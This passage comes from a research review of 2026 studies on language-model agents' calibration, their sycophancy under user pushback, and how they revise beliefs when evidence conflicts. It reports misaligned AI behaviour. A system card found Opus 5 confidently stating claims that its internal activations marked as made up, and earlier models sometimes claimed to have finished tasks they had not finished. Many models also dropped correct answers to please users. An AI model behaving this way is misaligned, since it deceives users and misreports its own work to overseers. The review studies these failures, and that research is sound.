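| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

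Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate for finished code that worked 22% of the time. The estimates also barely separated successful attempts from failed ones. Given a random success and a random failure, a reviewer gave the success the higher estimate only 51–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The table also shows that Claude's estimates were inconsistent over time. A consistent forecaster's average estimate shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, but Claude's fell from 64% to 17% and then rose to 61%. Its confidence fell almost equally in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the drop wasn't a response to failure. The prompts may explain some of the drift, since the one used partway through included a question about signs of confusion.

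Telling the reviewer to find bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for working and broken code, so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for broken code, but with only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the feedback that Xuan and colleagues think limits overconfidence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how confident an agent would be after running its own tests. Kaddour and colleagues also had no versions of the models without environment training to compare. The models weren't well calibrated despite whatever training they had, but that training may still have improved their calibration.

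### What developers report

Developers' reports on newer models, which have had extensive training as agents, include some related figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer without looking anything up. Accuracy was 11% higher than for the earlier Opus 4.8, but the rate of false answers was also 6% higher, because Opus 5 declined fewer questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, similarly reports that the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was about the same.

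These figures don't measure calibration, because the test doesn't record how confident the model was. A right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A well-calibrated model that learned more facts would therefore answer more questions, and could give more wrong answers.

The card for Opus 5 has more direct evidence of a problem. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Using a tool that translates a model's activations into short descriptions, its researchers also found that the model sometimes represented a claim as made up while stating it. They used an early version of the model and mostly looked at transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so this doesn't show how often it happens. But it suggests that the model doesn't believe some of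 the false statements it makes.

Opus 5 did much better when it could check the facts. In one test, a colleague gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before running anything, and Opus 5 scored close to the maximum. In another test, it had to investigate a failing job without shutting down a healthy machine, and it reached the right conclusion every time. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to say it had finished a task when it hadn't.

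This contrast is consistent with the idea that training in environments teaches models to check their beliefs when they can, but does little for questions they have to answer from memory. However, Anthropic changes the data, the model and several kinds of training between releases, and doesn't report results for a matching model trained only on text. The tests also differ in ways other than whether the model can check its answers. The improvement could, for instance, come entirely from fine-tuning on examples of careful work rather than from acting in environments.

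### Rewarding agents for accurate confidence

Experiments that change the reward give clearer answers about cause. Xuan and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search the stored copy of Wikipedia and state their confidence. They first tried the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. Under that reward, a correct answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Xuan and colleagues wanted every correct answer to earn more than any wrong one, so they designed a new reward. For a stated confidence q,

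reward = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if the answer is right, and −β₂q² if it is wrong

where β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers that set how much confidence matters. A right answer always earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

Suppose both numbers are 1 and the agent has a chance p of being right. If it states p honestly, its average reward is p + p², compared with p² under the earlier reward. On a hard question with a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.11 on average instead of 0.01. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under both rewards, so the agent now has a stronger reason to try.

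The new reward favours honesty only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. In general, the most profitable confidence to state is

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with a 60% chance of being right would do best by saying 43%.

These are the accuracy and ECE of the trained agents, averaged over the three models. The third set of questions, SimpleQA Verified, was not part of the training:

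| Reward | NQ | HotpotQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50%, ECE 0.45 | 43%, ECE 0.51 | 39%, ECE 0.45 |
| With the full Brier penalty | 39%, ECE 0.14 | 37%, ECE 0.22 | 26%, ECE 0.04 |
| With a third of the Brier penalty | 52%, ECE 0.29 | 42%, ECE 0.33 | 39%, ECE 0.17 |
| The new reward | 53%, ECE 0.27 | 44%, ECE 0.29 | 40%, ECE 0.15 |

The full Brier penalty produced the best calibration but greatly reduced accuracy. The agents seem to have given up on many questions and said so, even though Damani and colleagues proved that an honest attempt earns more reward than giving up. On hard questions the difference is very small, and an agent that hasn't yet learned to state low confidence earns more by giving up. With the new reward, ECE fell by two-fifths to two-thirds on average, and accuracy didn't fall.

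However, the agents probably didn't learn to express degrees of confidence. For two of the three models, the Brier score and the ECE under the new reward are almost identical, as happens when an agent only ever reports 0% or 100% confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores on NQ are consistent with an agent that reported 100% for about three-quarters of its answers, 60% of which were right, and 0% for the rest. Such reports are useful for spotting failures, but they are far from well-calibrated confidence, where answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

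The new reward also helped with the code interpreter, where ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500 and from about 0.69 on both AIME sets to 0.57 and 0.52. The agent was still badly overconfident on the hardest problems, even with a reward for accurate confidence and error messages, which don't catch programs that run but calculate the wrong thing.

Part of the difficulty may be how a model states confidence before reinforcement learning begins. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models that reason at length tend to state confidence within a narrow range, and continue to do so during reinforcement learning even when the reward penalises it. Fine-tuning the models on confidence beforehand improved the results of all five reinforcement learning methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

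### Learning how often it fails

In Xuan and colleagues' comparison, the agents rewarded only for correct answers weren't trained to state their confidence, so some of the improvement may have come from practice at stating it. Hathidara's experiment with the household game ALFWorld avoids this problem because it also rewarded the control version for stating its confidence.

Calibration improved only in the four agents trained with an added reward for accurate confidence. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.05 to 0.12, compared with 0.42 for the untrained agent and 0.43 for the control, which was trained without that reward. All five trained agents succeeded about as often as the untrained one.

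These four agents mostly learned that they usually fail. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, partly because failed attempts last longer, but the untrained agent's average confidence was 48%. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step, whatever the task, would have an ECE near zero. Its Brier score would be 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, which is at best slightly better.

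The trained agents did learn something about individual tasks, though. With random sampling switched off, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at its first step on all 64 tasks in one check. After training, first-step confidence was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one in 64–70% of pairs, compared with 57% for the control. The agent states this confidence before the game has responded to any of its actions, so it must be relying on what it learned from past outcomes about which tasks it can do. Consequences did correct the model's beliefs about itself here, but this required a reward that scored those beliefs.

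A model doesn't need further training for its confidence to reflect its usual failure rate. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) left the agent unchanged and trained a small separate program to predict success from the probabilities of the tokens the agent had written. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.66 for the agent's stated confidence to 0.03 for the program. But the program was hardly better at telling successes from failures. Given one of each, it ranked the success higher 64% of the time, compared with 61% for the agent's stated confidence. On easier factual questions, the program did so 75% of the time, compared with 66% for the agent, so the token probabilities contained information that the agent's stated confidence didn't reflect.

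The evidence that a reward for accurate confidence improves calibration is therefore much stronger than the evidence that tool feedback does. Researchers could test the effect of error messages by training two agents with the same code interpreter, questions and reward, and hiding the messages from one. If feedback that exposes mistakes improves calibration, the agent that sees the messages should become less confident when its programs are wrong, including when they run without an error.

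## Do trained agents hold their beliefs against pressure and revise them on evidence?

How confident an agent is matters most when something contradicts it. A user may say that its answer is wrong, or a search result may disagree with it. The interaction view predicts that a model trained on the results of its own actions will keep its answer when a user merely objects, and change it when there is contrary evidence. The right response depends on what the challenge contains and on whether the belief is true:

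| | The user merely objects | There is good evidence against the belief |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is right | Check it and keep it | Become less confident and look for more evidence |
| The belief is wrong | Check it, and change it if the check finds a mistake | Change it |

The model has no direct information about which row it is in, only its confidence and whatever it finds by checking. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* therefore requires only that a model not give way more often when it is more confident, a standard much like the one in Pal and colleagues' test.

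Even a bare objection can be weak evidence. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, a model that was 90% sure of its answer should have a confidence of

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.24 = 0.75

so it should keep the answer. A model that was only 60% sure should drop to 33% and reconsider. In most experiments, however, the researchers object to every answer they test, so the objection contains no information, although the model can't know that.

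Many studies report a flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after a challenge. A low flip rate is not necessarily good, because a model that ignored every challenge would have a flip rate of zero and keep all its answers, including the wrong ones.

### Objections without a reason

Small models often abandon correct answers when challenged. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then objected in one of four ways, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and dropped another 1.4% without settling on a new answer. For Llama, the figures were 43.1% and 8.2%. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led Qwen to the right one only 12.5% of the time and Llama only 14.0%.

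These rates aren't exact opposites, because it is harder to replace a wrong answer with the right one than to replace a right answer with any of many wrong ones. Even so, if Qwen started with half its answers right, an objection to every answer would lower its accuracy to about 35%.

The most effective objection also differed between the models. Qwen switched to a wrong answer most often when the user simply doubted its original answer, and Llama when the user said the answer was upsetting. A ranking of models by flip rate could therefore depend on which objection the researchers chose.

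Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same problem in eleven models from leading companies. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They ran about 760,000 replays, each of which shows a model a question, an answer already given and one line from the user, then asks for the answer again. A matching control leaves out the user's line, to account for answers that would have changed anyway. The line's effect is how much more often answers change with it than without it.

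On 240 short moral dilemmas, some models changed their answers more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, and others when the user only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, how they ranked on yielding to opinions had almost no relation to how they ranked on yielding to disputes.

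Models also gave way much more when they were already unsure. Huang and Zhang measured how unsure a model was by asking it each question 21 times beforehand. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the model's answers had been divided than on those where all 21 had agreed. A reasonable believer would do roughly the same, but the dilemmas have no answer key, so we can't tell whether the changes were improvements.

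Huang and Zhang had six of the models follow a small arithmetic program through many rounds and say whether a number ended above a threshold. When given an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It did this by working the problem out again. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% without pressure to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer.

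Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, dropped right answers more often than wrong ones when given the same opinion, by 16.5 points. When it showed no calculations, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A flip rate would count both Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's abandoned right answers as faults.

### Models trained to reason

If challenges help by making a model check its work, models trained to reason at length should respond to them better. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine such models on multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers gave it eight challenges in random order, consisting of doubts, insults, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer.

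The only comparison model without reasoning training was GPT-4o, which had done best in an earlier study of the same kind. Its accuracy averaged 91.3% over the eight challenges. Seven of the nine reasoning models averaged between 95.0% and 98.9%, but DeepSeek R1 averaged 89.9% and Claude 4.5 averaged 86.3%. On a measure that penalises early mistakes more than late ones, every reasoning model except Claude 4.5 beat GPT-4o, though the differences were fairly small.

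This is weak evidence about training, because the nine models differ from GPT-4o in much more than how they learned to reason. The test also covers only one case from the table above, in which the model's belief is right and there is no evidence against it, so a model that never changed its mind would have got a perfect score.

Reasoning may also make a model hold to its answer more firmly, whether or not the answer is right. In another experiment, on 21 arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's answers with ones they had written. Pressure made the model abandon right answers 17 to 32 percentage points more often when they included only the final number and verdict, but only 4 to 6 points more often when they included the full calculation. Including a calculation with one planted mistake also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer when the user disputed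 it. However, Sonnet still corrected many of these mistakes, and it was unclear whether including the calculation protected right answers on a fresh set of problems, so the result may not generalize.

### Where giving way comes from

Comparing versions of the same model at different stages of training gives better evidence about causes. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models from five families. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

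The base models abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every confidence level, and almost none of those they were most confident in. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. The released models typically abandoned more than half of the correct answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. The change was already present after fine-tuning on example conversations, before any training on human preferences.

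The effect was stronger when the user named a wrong answer. The further-trained versions then switched to that answer on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, and most switched almost regardless of how certain they had been. Qwen2.5 Instruct, however, switched on nearly all its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that most of the other released models were complying with the user rather than updating on evidence.

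Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 model versions from 30 lines of development and reached a different conclusion. In most lines, models already gave way to opposing opinions before fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and later training sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the average tendency to do so. In OLMo-3 7B, the tendency rose when developers added example instructions and replies to the later part of pretraining. The effect of an opposing opinion, compared with a neutral remark, rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 training steps.

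The two studies measure different things. Yao and colleagues challenged answers the models had generated, mostly to factual questions, while Huang and Cai wrote the answers into the conversation and used mainly moral dilemmas. A base model may have little tendency to keep an answer it didn't generate. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, OLMo-3 7B changed the inserted answer 46% of the time after only a neutral remark, so it hardly held a belief that pressure could overturn.

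Huang and Cai's data also include five versions of OLMo-3 7B that had reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, with no fine-tuning in between. They measured how well the base model's behaviour predicted which questions the trained model would give way on, beyond the answers it would have changed anyway. The score, where 1 is perfect prediction, was 0.94 for the version trained on maths and 0.91 for the one trained on code, but 0.33 for the one trained to follow instructions. It was below 0.1 for two versions that did have fine-tuning.

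Reinforcement learning on maths and code therefore seems to have left the model's weak points mostly where they were. But the result depends on the format. For a version trained on general tasks, the score was 0.81 with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and 0.20 with the model's chat format. This training also had no persistent environment designed to let the model test its beliefs, so it provides little evidence about how acting and seeing the results would affect them.

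Placing a model in an agent system can change its behaviour without further training. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding turns, feedback and chances to reconsider raised truth bias, a tendency to accept statements as true, by about 11 points. The rise was almost the same in models with and without reasoning training. Comparing a trained agent with an ordinary chatbot would therefore mix this effect with any effect of the agent's training.

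### Contradictory evidence

The right response to evidence is harder to define, because evidence can be false. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to change six models' yes-or-no answers with up to four rounds of false but persuasive messages written by GPT-4o. On general-knowledge questions, the basic version of these messages misled GPT-4o mini on 16% of questions and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 96%. Larger models were not always more resistant, since Qwen 2.5 72B did worse overall than the 7-billion-parameter version.

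A model that reads invented statistics and can't look anything up could reasonably shift its beliefs somewhat, since it has no direct way to tell that the statistics are invented. An agent with tools could check them, so we might expect agents to handle contradictions better.

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested four agent systems, one of them with two different models. In one test, an agent received a factual question with two passages that gave contradictory answers. In the control, it received the same question with two passages that agreed on the right answer. All the agents could also search for more information. Claude Code has no results for this test because its model showed no strong prior belief on the questions. The other systems lost more than 30 points of accuracy:

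| Agent system and model | Passages agree | Passages contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 58.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an 8B model | 39.0% | 3.0% |

These scores are surprisingly low, because if one of the two passages is right, an agent that picks one at random should be right about half the time. Part of the drop may come from the grading, which for some questions required an exact match with the reference answer. On those questions, an agent that replied "the sources disagree" would be marked wrong, although this could be the best response.

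In longer research tasks, conflicts arose on their own as the agents worked. Sun and colleagues chose questions on which the underlying model was confident of a wrong answer, then checked whether the agent noticed the conflict, took another step to resolve it and stated any remaining uncertainty. Claude Code scored 90 out of 100 for recognising conflicts on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches, but when its final answer was wrong, it often mentioned no uncertainty.

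In episodes that ended with a wrong answer, agents mentioned the right answer most often in the first tenth of the episode. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that agents come across a conflict early and don't follow it up. But agents that ended with the right answer also mentioned their old wrong belief mostly at the start, and they were right to drop it. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that agents forget about conflicts.

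Asking agents to name unresolved conflicts made them express uncertainty more often but did not make them more accurate. On MoNaCo, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the share of OpenHands' wrong answers that expressed uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The model could evidently express doubt but normally didn't. Sun and colleagues suggest, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that training and benchmarks may discourage models from expressing doubt. Search training could add to the problem, because in Xuan and colleagues' experiment it made a small model more confident in its wrong answers.

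A request can also contain a hidden contradiction. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 such tasks. In some, the user's request assumed something false, such as when a user who thought sushi came from Korea asked for its import tariff. In others, the user gave an email address that matched a customer's record but a name that didn't. In a third group, an old contact record conflicted with a newer one. To succeed, the model had to notice the conflict and avoid a harmful action, such as revealing private data.

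No model did well on all three kinds of task. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 80% of the tasks with conflicting records but on only 7% of those with false assumptions. MiniMax-M3 had the best score on false assumptions, 68%, but succeeded on only 38% of the tasks where customers' details didn't match.

A model can resist a user who says it is wrong and still accept a false claim included in a request, so a low flip rate can reveal little. In the test by Li and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b changed its answers less than almost any other model when users objected. In KC-Bench, however, it succeeded on only 8% of the tasks with false assumptions, 12% of those with mismatched details and 23% of those with conflicting records.

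### Training models when to keep a belief and when to change it

Training can make a model more resistant to persuasion. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of false persuasion that the models had failed to resist. The share of questions on which Mistral 7B was not misled rose from 36% to 79%, and GPT-4o mini reached 99%, but the Llama models stayed below 14%. The score measures only whether a model gives up right answers, so a stubborn model could score as well as one with good judgement.

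Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, tested both sides with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule decides whether three numbers get a "yes" or a "no", and the model must list every rule that still fits the evidence. Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers are in ascending order, that they add up to more than 10, or that they are all even:

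- The numbers 2, 4, 6 get a "yes", which fits all three rules.
- The numbers 3, 5, 9 get a "yes", which rules out "all even".
- The numbers 9, 5, 1 get a "no", which rules out "more than 10" and leaves only "ascending order".

If 1, 2, 20 then gets a "yes", this adds no new information and the model should keep its answer. But if the user reports that 9, 5, 1 should have been a "yes", the model has to drop "ascending order" and bring back "more than 10". If the user claims to be an expert who favours a different rule, the model should ignore this. The other task has the same structure, with meter readings as evidence and faults in an electrical circuit as the possibilities.

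Xu and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning, each on one task at a time. The reward was the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, so naming one of two remaining rules earned 0.5. The training included redundant evidence and corrections, but no irrelevant pressure. The table gives failure rates on new problems:

| Model and training | Rules: keep | Rules: update | Rules: ignore pressure | Circuits: keep | Circuits: update | Circuits: ignore pressure |
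|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Trained on rules | 0% | 2% | 20% | 6% | 28% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 42% | 74% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

These rates are higher than single-attempt failure rates would be, because a problem counted as a failure if any of three attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, a rate of 47% would mean that each attempt failed about 19% of the time. The improvement is still large, and the models got better at both keeping and changing beliefs, so they didn't simply become stubborn. Prompt instructions explaining how to track the evidence helped much less, and sometimes made Qwen3.5-9B worse.

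Some of the gain probably comes from better logic. A model that can't work out which rules fit the evidence will fail all three tests, however steady its beliefs are. But Xu and colleagues also had the models rank the possibilities, and an untrained model sometimes ranked a correct rule first and then left it off its list. Training reduced this mismatch, so it also brought the models' answers closer to what they already seemed to believe.

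Of the studies here, BeliefTrack comes closest to testing the interaction view's prediction, but its models never acted. Xu and colleagues wrote the evidence in advance, so a model couldn't choose three numbers to try or a part of the circuit to measure. The reward also scored the stated beliefs directly. The results therefore support the reward view more than the interaction view. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) does train agents to update a stated belief with each action they take in a simulated environment, but the improvements it reports are in task success, which doesn't show how well the agents revise their beliefs.

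None of these studies compares how the same model responds to objections and to evidence before and after environment training. Yao and colleagues, like Huang and Cai, follow models through their ordinary training. Huang and colleagues fine-tune models on conversations, and the other studies of pushback and conflicting evidence test finished models. Whether environment training changes how well models resist contradiction is therefore largely untested.

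Researchers could fill this gap by running the test described earlier on a coding agent before and after the training. In that test, either a user or a second run of a program contradicts the program's first output. If the training taught good judgement, the agent should afterwards change its belief less often when the user contradicts the output, and at least as often when the second run does.

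## Do persistence and experiment matter, and do gains spread to other subjects?

Most environment training is both persistent and experimentable, so its results don't show which property helps. Persistence could correct a model's beliefs about what it did earlier. If an agent is wrong about which cabinet it put a mug in, it will find out when it opens the cabinet and the mug isn't there. Experiments could correct its beliefs about how things work.

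### A secret that nothing records

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested what happens when nothing outside the model records its choice. In a version of twenty questions, the model received ten numbers, secretly picked one, and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which number the model had picked, so that asking couldn't affect the game.

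The models kept changing their pick. In the number game, they changed it on 17% of turns (Seed-1.6) to 100% of turns (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). When they chose among ten named things, such as animals and landmarks, the rate was 11–38%. At least 94% of games included a change.

The changes often didn't show in the answers. For example, a model might pick a polar bear, give several answers that are also true of a panda, and then name the panda when asked. GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns, but a judge model found no contradictions in its answers. A model that only has to write "yes" or "no" doesn't need to settle on a number, since it can work out one that fits its answers when asked. Luo and colleagues report that models kept their target when the context stated it, but give no figures.

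These results suggest that a model's memory of its own unwritten decisions is unreliable. An agent in a persistent environment needs this memory less, because it can often look at what it did. A secret pick is a choice, not a belief about the world, so the results don't mean that a model's belief about the capital of France is equally unstable.

Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on the number game in two ways, and each improved one kind of consistency with little or no effect on the other. Penalising the model for moving away from its first pick reduced changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but its answers still contained a contradiction in every game. Ordinary fine-tuning on games without contradictions reduced the share of games with a contradiction from 100% to 14%, but the model still changed its pick on 32% of turns.

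### Worlds that start again

Most training environments for agents persist only within an episode. In ALFWorld, a mug stays where the agent puts it until the task ends, and the next task starts in a fresh copy of a house. An agent that deletes a file it will need next week can't learn from the mistake if next week's episode begins with the file restored. *No Reset* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning for agents uses isolated tasks, each with a fresh context. *Connect the Dots* (2026) also describes a lack of training for agents meant to keep working for long periods, and adds that current agents often act overconfidently on wrong assumptions.

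Some methods carry information past the reset. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025), an agent attempts the same task several times in a row, and rewards from later attempts also count, at a discount, towards earlier ones. Suppose an agent can spend its first attempt looking around, fail, and be certain to succeed on the second. Or it can guess both times, with a 25% chance of success each time. If the discount is 0.6, the average rewards are

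- exploring first: 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6
- guessing twice: 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.4

If only the first attempt counted, an agent would earn 0.25 for guessing and nothing for exploring. Training across attempts can reward the agent for what it finds out by exploring.

But each attempt starts from the same initial state. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) has a similar design, in which the environment resets between attempts but the whole transcript stays in the context. If the agent breaks a vase, the vase is whole again on the next attempt. These methods teach a model to learn from the record of its earlier attempts, but not to deal with lasting damage.

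The training in *No Reset* lets consequences last, because the model, Muse Glimmer-30B, works through six tasks in a row without a reset. Its sessions start with about 100,000 tokens of history. The paper tracks the gap between the model's success on tasks in a sequence and its success on separate tasks. A smaller gap could mean that the model has more accurate beliefs about what it did earlier, or that it handles long contexts better. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by regularly asking the model about the state of the environment and comparing its answers with the actual state.

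### Paying to check

An agent in a changing world can keep its beliefs accurate by checking them, but each check takes time. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built three small simulations to study this trade-off. One involves tools that depend on one another, and the other two involve moving objects and routes that open and close. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o mini, keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available. It can use a step to check the true value of one item, but only a limited number of times.

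Agents using the EnvProbe method decide what to check by adding four scores: how important the item is to the task, how closely it relates to the next action, how long ago the agent last checked it, and how unsure the agent says it is. In the tool simulation, these agents ended with 43% of their beliefs correct, compared with 31% for agents that checked at regular intervals. In the other two simulations, the figures were 34% and 30%.

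In the simulations involving objects and routes, agents that never checked anything had 39% of their beliefs correct, compared with 34% for agents using EnvProbe. This doesn't support Song and Cai's conclusion that checking makes beliefs substantially more accurate than not checking. The comparison is rough, because another method's scores suggest that the paper's comparisons don't all cover the same episodes. The tool result also warrants caution because, by Song and Cai's count, none of EnvProbe's checks there corrected a false belief. They attribute this to a limitation of the scoring, which is plausible, because a method that was told which beliefs were false also scored zero.

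The agent's own uncertainty was a poor guide to what it should check. Leaving out its uncertainty score raised the share of correct beliefs in the tool simulation from 43% to 49%. An agent that checks only what it is unsure of will miss every false belief it is confident in. This could be a serious limitation, since trained agents are often overconfident.

More accurate beliefs also didn't guarantee more success. Without the uncertainty score, agents completed only 8% of tasks, compared with 21% for the full method. Song and Cai explain the trade-off with a simple limit. If an agent has H steps, uses P of them for checks and needs K useful actions, and each action has at most a probability η of being useful, then

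chance of success ≤ η(H − P) / K

With 20 steps, 8 useful actions needed and η = 0.5, an agent that makes 10 checks can't succeed more than 0.5 × 10 / 8 ≈ 63% of the time. With four checks, the limit is 100%. Checks can still make up for the steps they use if they make the remaining actions more useful.

### Written rules that can fail

A check in these simulations reveals the answer, whereas an experiment usually gives only evidence that the agent has to interpret. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes down general rules about its environment and tests them. Each rule predicts the result of an action under certain conditions. When a prediction fails, the agent proposes a new rule, but it can't rely on that rule until enough separate episodes and tests support it. If the rule fails later, it can be narrowed or removed. The rules persist when the environment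 resets, but the model's weights never change.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to cool a mug. While cooling bread, it had formed the rule that it must be holding the object and be at the open fridge, and cooling a lettuce had later supported this rule. The agent therefore went to the fridge first and finished in 10 decisions. Without learned rules, the same agent tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, saw "Nothing happens", and still hadn't succeeded when it reached the 50-decision limit. Over 134 tasks, the rules raised the success rate from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4.

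In a second environment, MiniGrid, the agent had to unlock a door and lift a box. After 20 episodes, the key that opened the door changed without warning. Some versions also had strange rules, such as that the box could be lifted only when the door was shut. On new test runs, the agent succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 1% without learned rules. When the old key stopped working, the agent dropped its rule, experimented again and found the new key.

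When Wang and colleagues turned off deliberate experiments in MiniGrid, the crucial rules never gained enough support for the agent to use them, and it did no better than without learned rules. This is good evidence that the agent needed data from experiments, but it doesn't show that the agent had to run them itself, because the researchers didn't give another agent a record of the same experiments. In ALFWorld, most of the useful rules came from ordinary attempts at tasks. Experiments seem to matter most when ordinary behaviour rarely produces the needed evidence. For example, few agents would ordinarily shut a door before lifting a box.

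Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization*, used a similar cycle to improve the program that controls a language model's tools and what goes into its context. A coding agent edits this program. It predicts which tasks each edit will help, tests the edit, and then corrects a written record of its beliefs. In one case, the agent predicted that answering from a summary of the evidence would help with tasks that had long histories. The edit fixed five tasks but broke four others. The agent then restricted the summary to cases with no usable answer, which fixed five more tasks and broke none.

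Adding the document to the process raised success rates on new tasks by 2 to 15 percentage points across five benchmarks. The largest gain, on general questions that require tools, was about 15 tasks out of 99, and the smallest was about three attempts out of 132.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the content of the document mattered. They gave another model the finished document, a copy with falsified conclusions, or no document, and had it predict the effects of edits. It predicted best with the true document, less well with the falsified copy, and worst with no document. The falsified copy may have helped because it still showed the model which kinds of effects to look for. The test drew on only four runs, but it measures whether the beliefs were accurate, not just whether the agent succeeded.

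Beliefs that work in one setting can also fail in another. One program had been built around a particular model, and the researchers replaced it with a model that wrote longer notes. Because the program kept putting all its notes back into the context, it ran out of context on 65 to 99 of 372 app tasks. At the highest reasoning setting, it succeeded on 52% of tasks, compared with 69% for the program developed without the document.

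In both projects, predicting and correcting changed the agent's notes, not what the model would believe without them. Written rules are easier to inspect and remove than rules learned in the weights, which would need more training to change. The results therefore support keeping and testing written beliefs, but they don't show that training on the same experience would make the model's other beliefs more consistent.

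### Choosing evidence or receiving it

If the interaction view is right, a model should gain more from choosing its own evidence than from being given the same evidence. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a network can learn to experiment by watching an expert, but their agents still ran their own experiments when tested. Other studies that compare choosing evidence with receiving it have conflicting results.

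*AgentIdeaBench* (2026) tested how well models propose research ideas after reading papers. Models scored 0.33 points higher when they searched for papers themselves than when they received a prepared set. The advantage disappeared when 28 models were given the papers their own searches had found but had to respond in one step. This suggests that the benefit didn't come only from finding better papers. It could have come from choosing each search based on the last one, or just from having several turns to think. The scores measure the quality of ideas, not the accuracy of beliefs.

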